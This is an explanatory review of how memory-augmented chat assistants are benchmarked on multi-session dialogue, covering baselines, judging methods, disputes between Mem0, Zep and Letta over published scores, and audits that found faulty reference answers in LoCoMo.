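# Evaluating Memory-Augmented Assistants on Multi-Session Dialogue Against No-Memory, Long-Context and Retrieval Baselines

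## Memory systems, the baselines and the two main benchmarks

Memory-augmented assistants are chat assistants that keep information from past conversations and use it in later ones. They run on large language models, whose weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed during a conversation. All of a model's information about a particular user comes from its context window, the text that the surrounding software supplies with each request. This text includes instructions, the current conversation, and anything else the developers choose to add. A new conversation starts with none of the old text in the window, so an assistant can remember a user's allergy only if another program saved a note about it, or the conversation itself, and put that text back.

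Researchers evaluate memory systems by asking questions about past conversations and comparing the answers with those the same language model gives without one. That baseline model may receive only the question, the entire history, or a few passages found by an ordinary search. A memory system may clearly outperform one of these baselines but show little or no advantage over another.

### Writing, retrieving, answering

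In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe nine existing systems, including ChatGPT's memory, using one three-step scheme. In the first step, writing, the system turns each session (one dated conversation) into entries in a store. Each entry has a value, the text the system may later retrieve, and a key, which the system searches by. The value can be the whole session, a single round (one user message and its reply), a summary, or one extracted fact.

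When a question arrives, the system retrieves passages from memory. It usually matches the question to the keys with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that lie close together when their meanings are similar. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that rescores the retrieved passages and keeps the best. The context budget limits how many passages or tokens the system may pass to the answer model, the language model that writes the reply to the user.

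Any of these steps can lead to a wrong answer. A summary may omit the needed fact before the question is asked, the search may rank it eleventh when only ten results are retrieved, or the answer model may answer incorrectly even with the fact in its context window.

Memory systems differ most in how much processing they do when they store a conversation. Raw-history retrieval keeps passages of the original conversation unchanged. Explicit-memory systems use a language model to write summaries, facts, notes or graphs from the history before any question comes. In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) built a raw store of 512-token passages with no language-model calls, whereas Mem0, a widely used system that extracts facts, made more than 1,000 calls for a single history.

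### A short history and some questions about it

An invented user has three sessions with an assistant in 2026.

- **12 January.** The user wants a worksheet on acids, and mentions teaching chemistry at a school in Leeds and visiting a sister in York at weekends.
- **3 April.** The user wants a packing list for a house move, and mentions a new job as a lab technician at a brewery in York.
- **21 September.** The user wants help wording a complaint to a milk supplier, and mentions having just started as quality manager at a dairy in Hull.

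On 1 October the user opens a new session and asks one of these questions.

| Type | Question | Right answer | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | What subject did I teach? | Chemistry | January |
| Multi-hop | Which job took me to my sister's city? | Lab technician at the brewery | January, April |
| Knowledge-update | What is my job now? | Quality manager at a dairy | September |
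| Trajectory | How has my work changed this year? | Teacher, then lab technician, then quality manager | All three |
| Abstention | What did the brewery pay me? | The user never mentioned it | None |

Knowledge-update and trajectory questions concern the same fact, but a system can easily answer one and fail the other. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this contrast. It tests whether a system can give the current state of a fact about a user, such as a job role, an earlier state, and how the fact changed over time. Neither of the two older benchmarks described below includes trajectory questions.

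### What each baseline hands the answer model

In the no-memory baseline, the answer model is given only the question, so its score measures how often it can guess correctly. A model that answers "maths" to the question about teaching will occasionally be right, but it will not guess the brewery. Wang got 2.2% with this baseline in June 2026, using GPT-4o-mini to answer the 500 questions of LongMemEval-S.

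That floor depends on how the model answers when it lacks the relevant information. Emergence AI's *SOTA on LongMemEval with RAG*, a company's report on its own system with GPT-4o as the answer model, lists 5.8% for replying "I don't know" every time and 18.8% for an entry labelled "Best Guess". Always replying "I don't know" scores above zero because 30 of the 500 questions are about things the user never mentioned (5.8% is 29 questions). If "Best Guess" means the model guessed without any memory, as the label suggests, guessing raises the score by 13 percentage points.

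The random-passage baseline controls for the effect of adding text, regardless of its relevance. A longer prompt might make a model less likely to refuse, or reveal what sort of person the user is. Wang drew about 5,000 tokens at random from each history and scored 3.2%, one percentage point above the no-memory baseline. A sample of that size covers only about 4% of the history, so it seldom includes the evidence, and the result suggests that irrelevant text has almost no effect by itself.

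The full-context baseline, also called the long-context baseline, gives the answer model the whole conversation history, or as much of it as fits in the context window. In the example, the model would read all three sessions, so any mistake would be a failure to find or combine information it had been given. To state the user's current job, it must notice that the September remark replaces the two earlier ones. This is easy with three short sessions but hard with fifty, most of them about something else.

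Raw-history retrieval tests whether search alone is enough. With a budget of two passages, each a whole session, search will probably return the January session for the question about teaching. The question about the current job is harder, because the September session is mostly about milk and mentions the job only in passing, so the two older sessions may look more similar to the question. The trajectory question cannot be answered under this budget, however good the search is, because the answer lies in three sessions and only two can be retrieved.

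Papers also call this baseline naive or raw RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), and its strength depends heavily on the setup. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) reuses a version from earlier work, which splits the dialogue into chunks of 4,096 tokens. A conversation in LoCoMo, one of the paper's two benchmarks, is about 16,600 tokens long, so the search has only about four chunks to choose from.

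An explicit-memory system, usually the kind being evaluated, would supply its own notes, and the outcome would depend on how it updates them. If new facts overwrite old ones, the store on 1 October holds "quality manager at a dairy", which answers the knowledge-update question but not the trajectory question. The store may also have lost the chemistry. If the system instead adds dated entries, the store holds all three jobs, and the search has to find them.

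In the oracle condition, the answer model doesn't have to search, because it receives only the sessions that annotators marked as evidence. These are from January for the teaching question, and from January and April for the one about the sister's city. If the model still answers incorrectly, it cannot reason its way to the answer, or there is a problem with the question or the marking. Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly from the evidence sessions alone, compared with 60.6% when it read the full LongMemEval-S history.

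The oracle score depends on how the model reads the evidence, so it is not a strict ceiling. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o to take notes on each session before answering, its oracle score rose to 92.4%. Emergence AI reports that an internal system scored higher than plain GPT-4o did with oracle evidence.

Few comparisons include all of these baselines. *Mem0* (2025), which introduced the fact-extracting system, lists six classes of baseline, including rival memory systems, retrieval at several chunk sizes, and full context, but it does not list no-memory or oracle runs. Without those runs, a reader cannot tell how many points the answer model could get by guessing, or how many it would miss even with perfect memory.

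### LoCoMo

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana et al., 2024) introduced LoCoMo, whose conversations are between two speakers rather than a user and an assistant. According to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026), two language-model agents, each with a persona and a graph of dated life events, talk over many sessions and sometimes share images, and human annotators check that each conversation is consistent throughout. The questions come in five categories: single-hop, multi-hop, temporal, open-domain (which needs outside knowledge as well as the conversation) and adversarial (which rests on a false premise).

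Descriptions of its size conflict. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) still describes the original paper's set of 50 conversations of about 300 turns each. The set that people run has fewer, longer conversations. *AMA* (2026) counts 10, averaging 27.2 sessions of 21.6 turns, or nearly 600 turns each.

Those 10 conversations come with 1,986 questions, and most papers score 1,540 of them. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) drops the 446 adversarial questions because they are not part of the standard setting. *RecMem* (2026) also calls the omission standard protocol and cites earlier papers that did the same, and the October 2026 paper on temporal localization still follows it. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* gives a reason beyond convention, which is that most baseline methods do not support these questions and that they mainly measure whether a system can recognize when a question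 is unanswerable. That description is fair, but an assistant that invents an answer to a question about the brewery's pay also has a memory problem, which the usual LoCoMo score does not measure.

Maharana and colleagues originally scored answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the reference. Humans scored 87.9. GPT-4-turbo, limited to the last 4,096 tokens, scored 32.1, and GPT-3.5-turbo with a 16,000-token window scored 37.8. These scores include the adversarial questions and come from the larger set, so they aren't comparable with current scores on the 1,540 questions.

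### LongMemEval

Wu and colleagues built LongMemEval around conversations with an assistant. They began with a list of 164 user attributes, from commuting habits to pets, and had a language model (Llama 3 70B) write an imaginary user's background for each. Language models then proposed roughly 1,000 questions and answers per question type. Most were poor, and human experts filtered and rewrote them, keeping about 5%.

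The experts broke each answer into evidence statements, and two copies of the model then generated a chat session around each statement. The copy playing the user had instructions to reveal the fact indirectly. For example, a user who has bought a car asks about car insurance. Annotators checked every evidence session and edited about 70% of them.

In the last stage, the team mixed each question's evidence sessions with unrelated ones and gave every session a date. Half of the unrelated sessions were simulated, and the other half came from two public collections of chat logs. Each test item consists of a dated series of sessions, a question, the date of the question, and a reference answer, or a rubric if the question is open-ended. The length of the history is adjustable, and two versions are standard. LongMemEval-S has about 115,000 tokens per question, or 39 to 66 sessions by Wang's count.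 LongMemEval-M has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

Both versions use the same 500 questions. Three question types draw on a single session and test a fact the user stated, something the assistant said, or a preference that should shape the reply. The other types are multi-session, knowledge updates, temporal reasoning and abstention. Multi-session questions combine facts from two or more sessions and correspond most closely to multi-hop questions. The 30 abstention questions are altered versions of questions from the other types, so breakdowns by type often count them under those types.

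*LycheeMemory V2* points out that LoCoMo has many questions on each conversation while LongMemEval has one on each history, which affects how to read their scores. A memory system builds 10 stores for LoCoMo and 500 for LongMemEval. If it stores one LoCoMo conversation badly, its answers to about 150 questions suffer together, so the 1,540 LoCoMo answers carry less information than 1,540 independent answers would.

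The filler sessions in LongMemEval's histories do not contradict the evidence, but at least a quarter of them come from strangers' chat logs. A system that tries to build a profile of one user is therefore working from several people's conversations, which probably puts it at a disadvantage against plain search. *Beyond Recall* (2026) objects that every target in LongMemEval is a fact stated in the conversation, so the test measures recall rather than understanding of how the person thinks. This is slightly overstated, because a total added up across sessions may not be stated in any of them. The objection does hold for the facts that make up the total, since the sessions state those.

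### Marking the answers

There are two ways to mark an answer, and they can disagree badly. Word-overlap scores count shared words. The commonest, F1, combines precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer to a question about the user's current job is "quality manager". The correct reply "You currently work as quality manager at Hull Dairy" has nine words, two of them in the reference, so precision is 2/9, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.36. The wrong reply "sales manager" scores higher, with an F1 of 0.5. BLEU-1, which some papers report alongside F1, is close to precision alone and gives the full sentence an even lower score.

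For this reason most recent work uses a judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference and the reply, then marks the reply right or wrong. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o with different instructions for different question types. The judge accepts a number of days that is off by one. On knowledge-update questions, it accepts a reply that mentions the old value as long as the reply gives the new one as the answer. They compared the judge with human experts on 30 questions per type and two answer models, and found agreement above 97% on average. Agreement was lowest, at 90%, on preference and abstention questions.

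That agreement applies only to one judge and one set of instructions. Wang graded the same benchmark using GPT-4o-mini with a single fixed prompt, while *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline* ran a GPT-4o-mini judge three times and averaged the results. LoCoMo has worse problems with its judges and answer key. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found 99 faulty reference answers among the 1,540.

### Gain, and the mix of questions behind it

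The benefit of a memory system is its gain over a named baseline, in percentage points:

Gain = accuracy with the memory system − accuracy with the baseline

A reported gain is meaningless unless its baseline is named. In Emergence AI's results, simple retrieval with GPT-4o scored 52.0%, which is 46.2 points above constant refusal but 33.2 above "Best Guess". Relative improvements are also hard to interpret without the baseline's score. *Mem0* reports a 26% relative improvement over OpenAI's memory, which would be 13 points if the baseline scored 50%.

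An overall score is also a weighted mean. If type *t* has *n_t* of the *N* questions, and the system gets a share *a_t* of them right, then

Overall accuracy = Σ (n_t / N) × a_t

and the overall gain is the same weighted sum of the gains on each type. The weights come from whoever assembled the benchmark. They do not reflect how often users ask each kind of question. *AMA* gives the counts for LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, and Wang those for LongMemEval-S, with the abstention questions folded into the other types.

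| Benchmark | Question type | Questions | Effect of a 10-point gain on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Single-hop | 841 | 5.5 points |
| LoCoMo | Temporal | 321 | 2.1 |
| LoCoMo | Multi-hop | 282 | 1.8 |
| LoCoMo | Open-domain | 96 | 0.6 |
| LongMemEval-S | Single-session (three types) | 156 | 3.1 |
| LongMemEval-S | Multi-session | 133 | 2.7 |
| LongMemEval-S | Temporal | 133 | 2.7 |
| LongMemEval-S | Knowledge-update | 78 | 1.6 |

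On LoCoMo, a point gained on single-hop questions adds three times as much to the overall score as a point gained on multi-hop questions. A system that gains 10 points on multi-hop questions and loses 4 on single-hop questions scores 0.4 points below its baseline overall, even though it may have been designed to improve multi-hop answers.

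## Comparisons of whole systems

Most published evidence for memory systems comes from the people who build them. A company or research group tests its new system on LoCoMo or LongMemEval and reports that it scores higher than its rivals. The Mem0 paper, which the company of the same name published in April 2025, is typical, and later papers copied many of its numbers.

### Mem0's table

Mem0 reads a conversation two messages at a time. GPT-4o-mini receives the new pair, a running summary and the ten previous messages, and extracts the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system looks up the ten most similar facts in the store. The model then either adds the new fact, updates an old one, deletes an old one that the new one contradicts, or does nothing. A second version stores people, places and the relations between them as a graph.

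*Mem0* compares both versions with six classes of baseline on LoCoMo's 1,540 questions:

- five older methods, among them MemGPT and A-Mem, mostly with word-overlap scores that seem to come from earlier papers
- LangMem, an open-source memory library
- raw-history retrieval, with seven passage lengths from 128 to 8,192 tokens
- the full context, about 26,000 tokens per conversation
- ChatGPT's own memory feature
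- Zep, a rival company's platform, which stores a conversation as a graph of dated facts

ChatGPT's memory had no API, so the Mem0 team pasted each conversation into a single chat, prompted ChatGPT to write dated memories, and gave all the memories to the answer model. Most of the memories lacked dates, which made the answers to questions about time much worse.

The main results, with GPT-4o-mini as the answer model, were these.

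| System | Tokens given to the answer model | Accuracy on LoCoMo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 26,031 | 72.90 |
| Mem0, graph version | 3,616 | 68.44 |
| Mem0 | 1,764 | 66.88 |
| Zep | 3,911 | 65.99 |
| Best raw-history retrieval (two 256-token passages) | about 512 | 60.97 |
| LangMem | 127 | 58.10 |
| ChatGPT memory | 4,437 | 52.90 |
| A-Mem | 2,520 | 48.38 |

The Mem0 paper's headline 26% improvement over OpenAI is a rise from 52.90 to 66.88, or 14 points. Mem0 scores 5.9 points above the best retrieval setting and 0.9 above Zep. The full-context baseline beats plain Mem0 by 6.0 points and the graph version by 4.5. The paper acknowledges this and defends Mem0 on speed and cost. A typical reply took 0.7 seconds with Mem0 and 9.9 seconds with the full context.

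The team tested the retrieval baseline with seven passage lengths but never gave the answer model more than two passages, so the baseline is weaker than the range of lengths suggests. It reasoned that more than two would cover the whole conversation. That is nearly true of 8,192-token passages, since three of them total about 24,600 tokens. But two 256-token passages, the best setting, cover 2% of the conversation and contain less than a third as much text as Mem0 supplied. Going from one 256-token passage to two raised accuracy from 50.15% to 60.97%, and the team did not try three.

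Mem0, as its makers configured it in April 2025 and with GPT-4o-mini reading its output, answered about 67% of LoCoMo's questions correctly, according to the judge. The table doesn't show which part of Mem0 produced the 5.9-point gain over retrieval. Its makers credit the short extracted facts, which they say cut out noise. But Mem0 also gave the answer model more text, from more places in the conversation, and either of those could account for the gain. Mem0's ±0.15 error bar comes from ten runs over the same ten conversations, so it measures variation between runs, not how the system would do on other people's conversations.

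### Zep and Letta object

Zep's *Redefining State of the Art Agent Memory* reports that its system scored 94.8% with GPT-4-Turbo on Deep Memory Retrieval, an older benchmark, against 93.4% for MemGPT, a figure Zep took from MemGPT's own paper. A later comparison page by Mem0 reports that GPT-4-Turbo scored 98.2% on the same benchmark when it read the full conversation.

Mem0's paper reported a score of 65.99% for Zep. Zep's reply, *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* (2025), lists three mistakes in how Mem0 set up its product. Mem0 gave both speakers the role of user, although that part of Zep expects one user and one assistant, so the software may have treated them as one person whose identity kept changing. Mem0 also put dates in the message text instead of the field Zep reads them from. Finally, it ran searches one after another, which would slow Zep down but not lower its accuracy. Zep reported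 75.14% after correcting these mistakes.

That figure was a correction. According to a comparison page by the data company Atlan, Zep first claimed 84%, Mem0 recalculated this as 58.44%, arguing that Zep had mishandled the adversarial questions, and Zep then settled on 75.14%. The gap between 84% and 58.44% is about 394 questions out of 1,540, which would fit a calculation that counted correct answers to most of the 446 adversarial questions but left those questions out of the total.

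Zep also argued that LoCoMo's conversations are too short to test memory, because the full-context baseline in Mem0's table beat a specialised memory system. It objected too that LoCoMo has no questions about facts that change, such as a new job. These criticisms are fair, but they also apply to Zep's own result of 75.14%, which is only 2.2 points above the full-context score in Mem0's table.

Letta, the company founded on MemGPT, had a different complaint. It said in *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) that it could not work out how Mem0 had loaded LoCoMo into MemGPT and that Mem0 had not answered its questions. Mem0's paper lists MemGPT among previously benchmarked methods and gives it no judge score, so the most likely explanation is that Mem0 copied old figures and never loaded LoCoMo into MemGPT.

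Letta then ran its own test in August 2025, attaching each LoCoMo history as a plain file to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The agent had to start with a semantic search, and could then search again with its own queries or look for exact text until it decided to answer. It scored 74.0%, compared with the 68.44% Mem0 had reported for its graph version.

Letta's explanation is that models use file tools well because they saw many file operations in training, so the agent's skill matters more than the memory store. The test supports a narrower claim, because Letta's software automatically splits and embeds attached files. The "plain file" was therefore raw-history retrieval with repeated searches. Letta also compared its own run with Mem0's published score without rerunning Mem0, so differences in prompts and scoring could account for some of the 5.6 points.

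### A retrieval baseline built properly

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, examined how well raw-history retrieval performs when it is carefully designed, using a pipeline called RAW-RAG.

1. It writes out each conversation with dates and image captions, and cuts it into windows of 256 tokens that overlap by 32.
2. It indexes each window with an embedding model and keeps the original text.
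3. For each question, the search finds the 128 closest windows.
4. A reranker keeps the best 15 of the 128.
5. The answer model receives those 15, usually extended to whole turns, and works out for itself which facts are current.

The authors compared this pipeline with about a dozen memory systems on LoCoMo, LongMemEval-S, MEME and MemoryAgentBench. MEME consists of 100 invented histories in which facts change and other facts depend on them. MemoryAgentBench has 2,071 questions from 14 sources, some of which are not conversations, such as detective stories and lists of labelled examples. The authors used two answer models on three of the benchmarks and one on LongMemEval-S, which gave seven settings.

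| Benchmark | Answer model | RAW-RAG (%) | Best rival memory system (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | GPT-4o-mini | 89.07 | MemMachine, 88.12 | +0.95 |
| LoCoMo | GPT-4.1-mini | 93.70 | EverMemOS, 93.05 | +0.65 |
| LongMemEval-S | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.53 | Memora, 87.40 | +0.13 |
| MEME | GPT-4o-mini | 39.30 | MemMachine, 37.06 | +2.24 |
| MEME | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.19 | MemMachine, 44.71 | −1.52 |
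| MemoryAgentBench | GPT-4o-mini | 48.32 | Memora, 43.84 | +4.48 |
| MemoryAgentBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.41 | Memora, 47.88 | +5.53 |

RAW-RAG came first in six of the seven comparisons, though several of the leads are too small to mean much. The 0.13-point margin on LongMemEval is less than one question in 500. In a later rerun of the LoCoMo test with GPT-4o-mini, variation in the answers and marking on the 1,499 questions whose evidence had not changed moved the total by 0.28 points. Telling the model to give the shortest possible answer lowered the LoCoMo score from 89.07% to 85.78% on the same retrieved evidence, a larger difference than five of the seven margins. The best memory systems and a careful search are therefore roughly level on the two chat benchmarks, while the leads on MemoryAgentBench are more reliable.

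RAW-RAG lost to a memory system in only one of the seven settings, MEME with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The winner, MemMachine, stores the original conversation, like RAW-RAG, along with the facts it extracts. Full context beat both by a wide margin in that setting, with 63.17%.

Bao and colleagues ran RAW-RAG themselves in every setting but took many of the rival scores from earlier papers. The EverMemOS score on LoCoMo, for example, is from that system's own paper, which used a different embedding model and reranker. When Bao and colleagues switched to those, RAW-RAG's score with GPT-4.1-mini rose to 94.55%, a gain larger than its original lead over EverMemOS, and the lead grew to 1.5 points. On LongMemEval-S, the same switch gave RAW-RAG 89.93%, against 83.00% for EverMemOS.

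The result was reversed on a fifth benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, which has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about which reply best suits a particular user. With GPT-4.1-mini, RAW-RAG scored 49.62% and came third, behind MemOS (50.72%) and EverMemOS (53.25%). Both keep a profile of the user, and RAW-RAG does not. Other systems with profiles scored about 40%, so a profile alone is not enough. Still, this result is the paper's best evidence that preparing notes in advance can help.

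### What happened when they added memory features

The same paper tests parts of the pipeline on MemoryAgentBench with GPT-4o-mini, starting from the default score of 48.32%.

| Change to RAW-RAG | Score (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the reranker | 44.40 | −3.92 |
| Keep 1 window instead of 15 | 36.59 | −11.73 |
| Keep 5 windows | 47.10 | −1.21 |
| Keep 120 windows | 33.74 | −14.57 |
| Index extracted facts | 28.70 | −19.62 |
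| Add summaries | 42.51 | −5.81 |
| Follow links in a graph | 42.54 | −5.78 |

Windows of 128 to 1,024 tokens all gave about the same result. All three memory features lowered the score. On the 11 sources with measurements of token use and running time, each feature used between 22 and 109 million language-model tokens and took between three and nine hours, while RAW-RAG took 12 minutes.

The 19.62-point loss probably comes from this experiment's settings and tasks rather than from fact extraction in general. The prompt allowed at most six facts per window, each under 28 words, and the answer model still received a fixed number of items, so it read far less text than before. The largest fall, from 47.68% to 15.37%, was on a group consisting mainly of tasks in which the model must learn labels from examples, and breaking the examples into facts probably separates them from their labels. Bao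 and colleagues raise both explanations and say that the experiment can't separate them.

Their test of Mem0 is cleaner because they changed only one thing. They recorded all 33,902 decisions that Mem0 made while storing LoCoMo, and found that only 4.39% were updates or deletions. Many of these were duplicates or malformed, and only 1.90% of all decisions changed the text of the store. When they turned each update into an addition and ignored each deletion, accuracy rose from 67.36% to 69.42%. Updating and deleting memories, which takes up much of Mem0's 2025 paper, did not help on this benchmark. However, LoCoMo has no category for changed facts, so these operations had little chance to help.

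Bao and colleagues also reviewed the retrieval baselines in 14 earlier evaluations. They found that six used passages that were too long, too few passages, or both. Mem0's baseline never used more than two passages, and the public configuration from Memobase, another memory project, used one. The paper on Nemori, a memory system from 2025, cut the history into passages of 4,096 tokens, and its retrieval baseline scored 30.20% on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini. Several other evaluations, including the original LongMemEval paper, had tuned the length and number of passages and lacked only a reranker.

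These diagnoses come from reading the papers, and the authors say that only reruns could measure how much each flaw affected the scores. Some of the diagnoses seem harsh given their own results. They fault one paper for using only five passages, but in their own tests five windows scored only 1.21 points below fifteen. Their general point is still hard to dispute, because "raw retrieval" has scored anywhere from 30% to 89% with the same answer model and benchmark. A gain over it may therefore reflect the baseline more than the memory system.

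### An agent that searches the chat log

*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) is a fuller test of Letta's idea of letting the model search repeatedly. Its system, ReFind, leaves the chat log unchanged and gives an agent a keyword search. The search uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It returns the five best matches, each with the two turns before and after it, and favours sessions that match in several places. The agent can limit a search to a range of dates, and the software skips sessions the agent has already seen. After at most four rounds of searching and note-taking, a separate step answers from the notes.

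With GPT-4o-mini, ReFind averaged 58.2% over six tasks from MemoryAgentBench. The best structured system, the graph-based HippoRAG 2, averaged 53.2%, and a single BM25 search averaged 48.8%. Li and colleagues ran only their own system here and took every other figure from the benchmark's 2025 paper.

They did the same in a second test on parts of LongMemEval, with GPT-5-mini as the answer model. ReFind scored 93.2% on 50 questions from LongMemEval-S and 89.3% on 15 questions from LongMemEval-M. The best rival, STITCH, scored 86.0% and 80.0%. The rival figures come from the STITCH paper, except those for one system that Li and colleagues reran. Each question in the 15-question set is worth 6.7 points, so ReFind's lead there is about one and a half questions.

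The paper's controls are more informative because Li and colleagues ran all of them. ReFind fell to 84.7% on LongMemEval-S and 68.9% on LongMemEval-M when allowed only one search. With all four rounds but without the features designed for chat logs, it scored 78.7% and 82.2%. Replacing keyword search with search by meaning did not improve the scores. Both the repeated searching and the chat features seem to matter, though these differences are also based on 50 and 15 questions.

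Copying old figures can distort comparisons in ways that readers easily miss. In Li and colleagues' table, Mem0 averages about 33% on the four retrieval tasks of MemoryAgentBench. When Bao and colleagues ran a 2026 version of Mem0 with the same answer model, it scored 57.9% on that group of tasks. The papers may not use the same questions, but the gap between these scores is far larger than the margins either paper reports. ReFind appears to lead Mem0 on these tasks by about 37 points using the copied figure and about 11 using the newer one.

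### One system, many scores

Mem0 has appeared in so many tables that its scores make a useful test case. The Nemori, RecMem and EverMemOS papers each reran Mem0, and the rows below give their results as reprinted by Bao and colleagues. The 36.0% score comes from the MemoryAgentBench paper, as reported by Li and colleagues, and covers 300 questions in that benchmark's own format.

| Where the score comes from | Answer model | LoCoMo (%) | LongMemEval (%) |
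|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0's paper, April 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | 66.88 | |
| Nemori's paper, 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | 61.30 | |
| Nemori's paper, 2025 | GPT-4.1-mini | 66.30 | |
| MemoryAgentBench's paper, 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | | 36.0 |
| RecMem's paper, 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | 58.64 | |
| RecMem's paper, 2026 | GPT-4.1-mini | 62.92 | |
| EverMemOS's paper, 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | 61.00 | |
| EverMemOS's paper, 2026 | GPT-4.1-mini | 64.20 | 66.40 |
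| Mem0's site, 2026, old algorithm | Not named | 71.4 | 67.8 |
| Mem0's site, 2026, new algorithm | Not named | 91.6 or 92.5 | 93.4 or 94.4 |

On LoCoMo, every rival's rerun of Mem0 scores below the 66.88% that Mem0 reported for itself, even with the stronger GPT-4.1-mini. Rivals might take less care over a competitor's settings, or Mem0 might have taken more care over its own. Zep's scores vary just as much. With GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, Nemori reports 58.50% for Zep, Mem0 65.99%, and EverMemOS 81.06%.

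The jump to 92.5% has several causes. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a redesigned system that supplies 6,956 tokens per LoCoMo question, about four times as many as in 2025. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) lists what changed. Mem0 now only adds facts and no longer updates or deletes them, a change that Bao and colleagues found helpful in the old version. It also stores facts stated by the assistant as well as by the user, links facts that mention the same people or things, and combines search by meaning with keyword search.

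The tested software also differs from what most researchers can run. According to Mem0's package page, the scores come from the company's paid platform, which has optimisations missing from the open-source version, and the search may return up to 200 memories. Hebb Mind, a rival project, reports in *LoCoMo* that it could not reproduce the 91.6% score with Mem0's public test code.

The original paper's overall score of 66.88% for Mem0 doesn't match its scores for the four question types. Bao and colleagues noticed that these give 62.14% when weighted by the number of questions of each type, but left both figures as published. The mismatch is almost certainly a labelling mistake. The published total comes out exactly if the "open-domain" score belongs to the 841 single-hop questions, the "single-hop" score to the 282 multi-hop questions, and the "multi-hop" score to the 96 open-domain questions.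 The same relabelling reproduces the published totals for Mem0's graph version, Zep and ChatGPT's memory to two decimal places, and LangMem's to within 0.01 points. Overall scores are unaffected, but anyone who quotes Mem0's 2025 results by question type, as Bao and colleagues do in their own tables, is probably using the wrong labels.

### The builders' account

On its leaderboard page, Mem0 attributes the conflicting scores to the choice of answering model, the choice of judging model, and whether a reranker or similar step comes in between. It notes that one competitor, ByteRover, has published both 92.2% and 96.1% for itself on LoCoMo. Mem0 also argues that accuracy means little without the number of tokens used, and that current benchmarks hardly test how well a system decides what to store, what to forget, and how to keep different users' memories separate. These are reasonable points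 in favour of explicit memory. Bao and colleagues grant some of them, since a raw store grows with the history and raises questions of privacy and deletion that their benchmarks don't cover.

The companies' comparisons with each other have not become more reliable. In April 2026, Mem0 reported LongMemEval scores of 93.4% for itself and 71.2% for Zep. The Zep score used GPT-4o, and Mem0 concedes that the two systems were run under different conditions. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* (2026) reports 90.2% for Zep and 90.4% for Mem0 on LongMemEval, and 94.7% for Zep and 91.6% for Mem0 on LoCoMo.

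Zep says it used the same prompts and the same judge for both systems. But the page lists Mem0's context as 6,956 tokens on LoCoMo and 6,787 on LongMemEval, exactly the figures in Mem0's own announcement. Zep seems to have taken at least those two figures from Mem0's publications rather than its own run.

Neither company's 2026 page reports a full-context score from the same run as its new results. Mem0 acknowledges this for its 93.4% score. Its 2025 paper included a full-context score, which was the highest in the comparison.

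## Audits of answer keys, judges and question labels

Mem0 and Zep disagree over a few points on LoCoMo, and both rely on the same reference answers, a language model to grade the replies, and labels that sort the questions into types. Most papers use all three without checking them. Several groups have now tested them and found faults large enough to change the outcome of a close comparison.

### Wrong reference answers

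The fullest audit of LoCoMo comes from Penfield Labs, a group that writes on Substack as penfieldlabs and has since proposed a replacement benchmark. It published its scripts and all 99 errors it found, which amount to 6.4% of the 1,540 questions. It counted only errors that could cause a correct reply to be marked wrong.

Some reference answers contain facts that appear nowhere in the conversation. One names a "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker wrote only "this beauty" and the image caption mentions a red sports car. The model name appears in the search text that annotators used to find a stock photo, which memory systems never read. Other answers give the wrong date. For example, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the answer key gives the Sunday. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker, so a system that tracks who said what will contradict the key.

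Other groups have found similar faults. Zep had already complained about misattributed speakers and about questions with several right answers, such as one asking when someone went camping when that person had camped in both July and August. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) reports finding many of the errors before reading the audit. *Ground Truth First* (2026) points to an open issue on the benchmark's repository. The best second count is in *LazyMem* (2026), whose three annotators found 19 faulty reference answers among 314 LoCoMo questions, or 6.1%. They were checking the judge's marks and only looked into reference answers that seemed suspicious, so they may have missed some. Their count is close enough to the audit's to make a figure of about 6% fairly safe.

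If 99 of the 1,540 reference answers are wrong, a perfect system should score about 93.6%. Yet Bao and colleagues' raw-retrieval pipeline scored 94.55% with GPT-4.1-mini as the answer model and a rival's embedding model and reranker. That is 1,456 answers marked correct, 15 more than the 1,441 questions with sound references. On at least 15 of the faulty questions, then, either the pipeline made the same mistake as the key or the judge accepted an answer that contradicted it, so gains at that level are weak evidence of better memory.

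Two systems often both lose the mark on a faulty question, which leaves the difference between their scores unchanged. The auditors therefore go too far when they also call the 6.4% error rate a noise floor that makes small differences between systems uninterpretable. The errors distort a comparison when they affect the two systems differently, as the speaker errors may when only one system tracks speakers well. LoCoMo-Plus, an extension that reuses all 1,540 questions unchanged, contains the same errors.

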